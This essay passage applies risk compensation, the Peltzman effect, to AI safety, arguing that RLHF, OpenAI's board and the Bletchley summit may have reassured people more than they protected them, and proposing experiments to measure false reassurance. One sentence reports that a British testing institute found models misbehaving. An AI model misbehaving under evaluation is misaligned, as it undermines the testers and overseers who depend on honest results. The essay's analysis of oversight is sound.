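People who feel safer often take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman. He studied the safety features, such as seat belts and better brakes, that American law required in new cars from the late 1960s. Engineers' estimates implied that these features would cut deaths among car occupants by about a fifth. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that they had not reduced total road deaths, because protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians.

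Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that adopted seat belt laws at different times and found that the laws saved lives and that drivers did not noticeably compensate by driving less carefully. The effect is probably strongest where people notice the protection and gain a lot by taking more risk, and a company with a profitable AI system is in that position.

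The total danger depends on how risky each use of a system is and how often people use it. The table shows this total, with the starting level set to 100.

| What a safety measure does to the risk of each use | Use stays the same | Use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 50 | 100 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 100 | 200 |

Even an effective safety measure can lose its benefit if people relax too much. If the measure merely seems to protect them, it can only do harm, because they become less careful while each use remains as risky as before. According to Quartz, Amodei's 2026 essay warns that badly drafted rules might produce "safety theater."

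Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique, has already made AI more widely used. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Anthropic's *Core views* acknowledges that people who work on AI safety often argue about whether it "really" counted as safety research, and maintains that it did, because later safety methods build on it. The method made each answer less likely to be harmful while also leading far more people to use AI.

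OpenAI's board is a clearer case of a safeguard that people could see but not rely on. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Eight years later the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, another review of Mallaby's book, lists OpenAI's board among failed attempts at governance, along with a review panel at DeepMind Health and the Bletchley summit.

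A failed safeguard raises the risk only if people would have been more careful without it. Some researchers might have refused to join OpenAI, and some donors might have refused to fund it, if they had known how little power its board had, but nobody has shown how many. The Bletchley summit may have let politicians feel they had dealt with the problem, but it also led to a British testing institute, which later found models misbehaving. Weak measures sometimes lead to strong ones, as when countries tightened the first Montreal Protocol.

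Psychologists could test for false reassurance by telling a random half of a large group that a government has begun testing AI models, then asking everyone how much they would trust the models and whether they want stricter laws. Inside companies, investigators could check whether staff give a system wider access after it passes a test, and whether they give as much access after a poor test as after a good one. If the access is the same, the poor test is making staff less careful without making the system safer.
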